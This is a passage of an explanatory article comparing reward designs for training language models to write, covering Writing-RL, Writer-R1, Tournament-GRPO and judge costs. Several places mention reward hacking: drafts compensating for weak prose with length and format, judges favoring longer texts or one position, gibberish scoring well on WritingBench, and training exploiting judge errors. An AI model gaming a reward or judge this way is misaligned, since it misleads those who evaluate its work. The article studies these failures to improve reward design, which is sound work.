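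Training scales the three rewards and then averages them, so a draft can make up for weak prose with the right length and format. If a draft's scaled rewards are −0.4 for quality, 0.6 for length and 0.4 for format, the average is 0.2, and training reinforces the draft even though its prose was below the group's average. *RLMR* (2025) addresses a similar problem by adjusting the rewards so that any draft that breaks one of the request's constraints counts as below average, however good its prose.

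The finished model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. On 200 real requests judged by GPT-4.1, it had a win rate of at least 62% against each of six leading models of 2025, counting ties as half a win. Three human annotators also favoured it over the two models they compared it with, but by a smaller margin, because they rated more pairs as equal.

These results don't isolate the value of separate rewards, because Wu and colleagues didn't remove the rewards one at a time. They tested the model without its planning stage and without its extra pretraining on books and reports, and both changes lowered its scores considerably.

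### References that get harder to beat

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also rewards a draft for beating a reference, but its references come from outside the group. Before training, several language models answer each request, and a judge sorts the answers by quality. The writing model first has to beat a response of about the same quality as its own. Once it wins, the next reference for that request is slightly better. A draft earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

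The strength of the reference matters a lot. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with fixed references and tested it on WritingBench, scored here out of 100.

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 83.71 |
| A separate score for each draft | 84.50 |
| Beating the model's own responses | 86.80 |
| Beating Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Beating DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
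| Beating the best available response | 82.51 |

Comparisons with a reference of suitable strength improved the model much more than separate scores did. References that were too strong made it worse than before, because it almost never won, which left it little to learn from. With references that grew stronger step by step, the score was 87.23.

The advantage over separate scores may come partly from the reference itself, because a judge that scores one draft alone has no good example to compare it with. The experiment therefore changed both the form of the judgement and the information available to the judge. The benchmark is also the one on which Jia and colleagues' gibberish did so well. Some human evidence supports the overall result. On 100 requests, annotators chose the responses of Lei and colleagues' models more often than those of the best models without this training.

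To save money, the researchers showed the judge each pair in only one order, with the writing model's draft always second. They expected the judge to favour the first text, which would make it slightly harder for the draft to win. A team that copies this should first check which position its own judge favours. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, while their own reward model initially favoured the second.

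*Writing-RL* and *LongWriter-Zero* date from 2025. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains a model to reflect on its drafts and revise them, reports better results than either.

### Rewards from a rubric

Graded scores can also work well as a reward if the judge has specific criteria. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests. The model first listed 15 to 20 possible criteria, merged them into 5 to 8, and then described what a text must do to earn each range of scores. The writing model saw the rubric along with the request. A judge then scored each draft on every criterion, and the reward was the total divided by the highest possible total.

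On HelloBench, a test of long responses, quality improved without the very long outputs of some rival models.

| Model | Quality score | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 0.682 | 1,561 |
| Writer-R1-8B | 0.733 | 1,835 |
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 0.713 | 2,712 |
| SuperWriter-7B | 0.579 | 9,498 |

Writer-R1's responses were about a third shorter than *LongWriter-Zero*'s and scored higher, so length alone can't explain its lead. But they were 18% longer than its starting model's, so some of the gain over that model could come from the judge favoring longer responses. Four human experts also scored the models' responses to WritingBench requests, giving Writer-R1-8B an average of 0.741, its starting model 0.592 and *LongWriter-Zero* 0.684.

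Most of the improvement came before the reward was used for training. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.681 to 0.816 on WritingBench after it learnt from selected examples with their rubrics, and then to 0.863 after reinforcement learning, which therefore supplied about a quarter of the gain. Zhao and colleagues also tried rubrics that a model wrote in one step. With those, reinforcement learning also added 0.047, but the final score was only 0.766. A team with a limited budget may gain more from better rubrics and examples than from a longer training run.

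### What pairwise rewards cost

Scoring 16 drafts takes 16 calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 calls. Comparing one reference draft with each of the others takes only 15, but the judge has to read two essays per call instead of one.

The table estimates the cost of reading the essays in a run of 200 steps with 32 prompts per step, assuming every essay has 2,400 words (about 3,200 tokens). It uses the price Lei and colleagues list for Qwen-Plus, $0.40 per million input tokens.

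| Method | Calls per prompt | Essays read per prompt | Reading cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each draft | 16 | 16 | $131 |
| Compare with one reference draft | 15 | 30 | $246 |
| Compare all pairs | 120 | 240 | $1,966 |

Instructions and the judge's written reasoning cost extra, and showing each pair in both orders doubles the cost of comparisons. Lei and colleagues spent about $609 once on the references, then about $54 on their judge in a full run.

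Comparing each draft with one reference takes less computation because it collects less information. A draft that barely beats the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better. Knockout tournaments are a compromise between this method and comparing all pairs, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of drafts. *IRPM* (2026) describes a knockout method whose computation grows only a little faster than the number of drafts. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a seeded knockout, which keeps likely winners apart in the early rounds, and its computation grows in direct proportion to the number of drafts.

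In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rewards by training a small Qwen model to write research reports, with eight drafts per request. They ran knockout tournaments between the drafts, each with seven comparisons and new random pairings, and added up each draft's wins.

| Reward | Comparisons per request | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per draft | none | 32.1 |
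| Scores by criterion, added together | none | 41.2 |
| Scores by criterion, scaled separately | none | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 50.6 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 55.0 |

Training with a single overall score gave 32.1, the same as leaving the model untrained. Scoring each criterion and scaling the results separately did as well as comparing all pairs, so a team that wants a reward that takes little compute can still use graded scores. Three knockouts should not do worse than two, but they did, which suggests a lot of chance variation. A larger Qwen model both gave the rewards and marked the final reports in this comparison, so training that exploited errors in its scoring would have raised the final score too.

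Tournament rewards, like other ratings based on comparisons, have no fixed standard, so the average reward can stay level while the writing improves or gets worse. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward only to check that the program was working, and judged progress with a separate test.
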